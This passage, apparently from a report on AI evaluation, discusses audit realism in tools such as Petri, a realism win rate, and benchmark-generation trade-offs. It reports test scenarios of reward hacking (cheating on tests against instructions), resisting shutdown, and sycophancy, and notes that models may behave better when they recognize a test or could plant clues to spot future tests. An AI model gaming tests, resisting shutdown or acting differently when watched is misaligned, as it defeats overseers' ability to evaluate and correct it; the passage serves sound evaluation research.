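Even an item with a correct answer key may not show how a model normally behaves, because a model that recognizes an invented scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Much of the work on this problem uses Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model follows a short seed instruction, plays the user and the tools, and adapts to what the tested model does. A judge then scores the transcript.

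Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue. Some, such as the target's unusual authority, are part of the task, and removing them would change what the scenario tests. Others, such as implausible users and inconsistent tool results, come from poor simulation.

The developers tried to reduce the avoidable clues by rewriting seed instructions with more concrete detail and adding a classifier that makes the auditor redo unrealistic messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. But the scenarios also became less effective at testing some behaviours. Opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more ordinary material, and some targets missed them. A lower score for taking drastic action without being asked could therefore mean that the target never noticed the opportunity.

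A target can also recognize a test without saying so. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, March 2026) studies a measure that doesn't depend on what the target says. A judge compares a transcript from an audit with one from real use and decides which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. It would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

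The researchers used five scenarios about *reward hacking*, which here means cheating on a programming task. The target had to fix a real bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass, and the user had told it not to change the tests. The researchers ran each scenario ten times. When the auditor invented everything, the average win rate was 4.6%. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, it was 32.8%.

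The judge described these audits as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of. Code that was less relevant to the task helped almost as much.

Real material helped much less in a scenario where the target learns that it is about to be shut down and has a way to prevent it. The win rate was close to zero even with the real material. Rewriting the seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the new version raised it only to 19.3%. These win rates come from comparisons with a different set of real transcripts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 32.8%. The judge was more likely to mistake a real transcript for a test if the user had asked for something harmful, so even a perfect simulation of a shutdown might often look like a test.

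Kissane and colleagues also tried giving the auditor examples of real user messages for tests of sycophancy, but this barely improved realism.

Making the coding audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Recognizing the test may not have affected its behaviour, or the audits may still not have been realistic enough, since the judge identified them as audits about two times in three. With 50 audits per version, the experiment may also have been too small to reliably detect a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

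The win rate is only an indirect measure of what the target noticed, because the judge had the whole transcript and a real one for comparison, while the target saw only one conversation as it developed. The real transcripts also came from small sets of 25 to 30, and one set consisted entirely of the first author's coding sessions.

Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0, which separates the auditor and target into components that users can change independently, and connects Petri with Bloom. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside real agent software with its real system prompt, though the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' replies. Anthropic has also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls it.

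*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes Dish and another recent method, critique refinement, in which the target comments on the realism of the auditor's draft messages and chooses the best version. Critique refinement roughly tripled the realism win rate for three of four targets and halved how often targets mentioned being tested. Dish also raised the win rate, and using both methods worked best, but the rate stayed below 50%.

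Making audits more realistic did not consistently raise targets' scores for worrying behaviour. Critique refinement raised the scores slightly for two Claude models and lowered them slightly for GPT-5.5. When the researchers instead spent a similar amount of computation on longer audits with more attempts, they found more worrying behaviour in the Claude models, but the audits were less realistic. Critique refinement also relies on honest help from the target, because a dishonest target could approve messages containing subtle clues that would help it recognize future tests.

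### Which failures each remedy reaches

| Remedy | Poorly understood concepts | Social bias | Dependence on wording | Similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge filter | Helps, except with shared misconceptions | Can worsen it | No help | Removes copies, but may reject unusual items |
| Human review | Helps, but costs time | Helps if reviewers see counts for the whole set | No help | Helps if reviewers see many items together |
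| Documents and data | Helps when the source settles the answer | Adds the source's own bias | Little help | Helps if the sources are varied |
| Real prompts, tools and code | Makes scenarios realistic, but doesn't correct keys | Depends on whose material it is | Little help | Varies the setting more than the idea |

A judge can make a test narrower without rejecting many items. If 20% of the items are unusual, and the judge rejects 40% of those but only 10% of the ordinary ones, unusual items fall to 14% of the test. A judge that marks down dialect or unfamiliar names as unclear would reduce the share of items about some groups in the same way.

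Choosing a generator for its valid items can also reduce variety. Among the generators tested for *YourBench*, o3-mini had the highest validity, at 96%, but the lowest diversity score, 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 32B had a diversity score of 0.93 but a validity of 81%. Validity and diversity don't always conflict, since DeepSeek V3 had a validity of 90% and a diversity score of 0.90.

Removing duplicates doesn't always change what a test measures. *YourBench* groups very similar questions and keeps one from each group, but weights it by the size of the group, so ten near-copies still count ten times in the final score. This saves computation and preserves the emphasis of the original set, including any emphasis that came only from the generator's tendencies.

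Real documents have their own social bias. For most of its knowledge questions, AutoBencher used only topics whose Wikipedia articles had at least 500,000 views, to ensure the topics mattered. This favours subjects that interest Wikipedia's readers and leaves out many that matter to smaller groups. Coding sessions from a few researchers are a similarly narrow sample of how people use AI, and paired items can't fill such gaps.

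None of these remedies solves the problem of wording. The judge's rubric, the reviewers' guidelines and the choice of documents can also change the score, so developers still need to test with several seeds.
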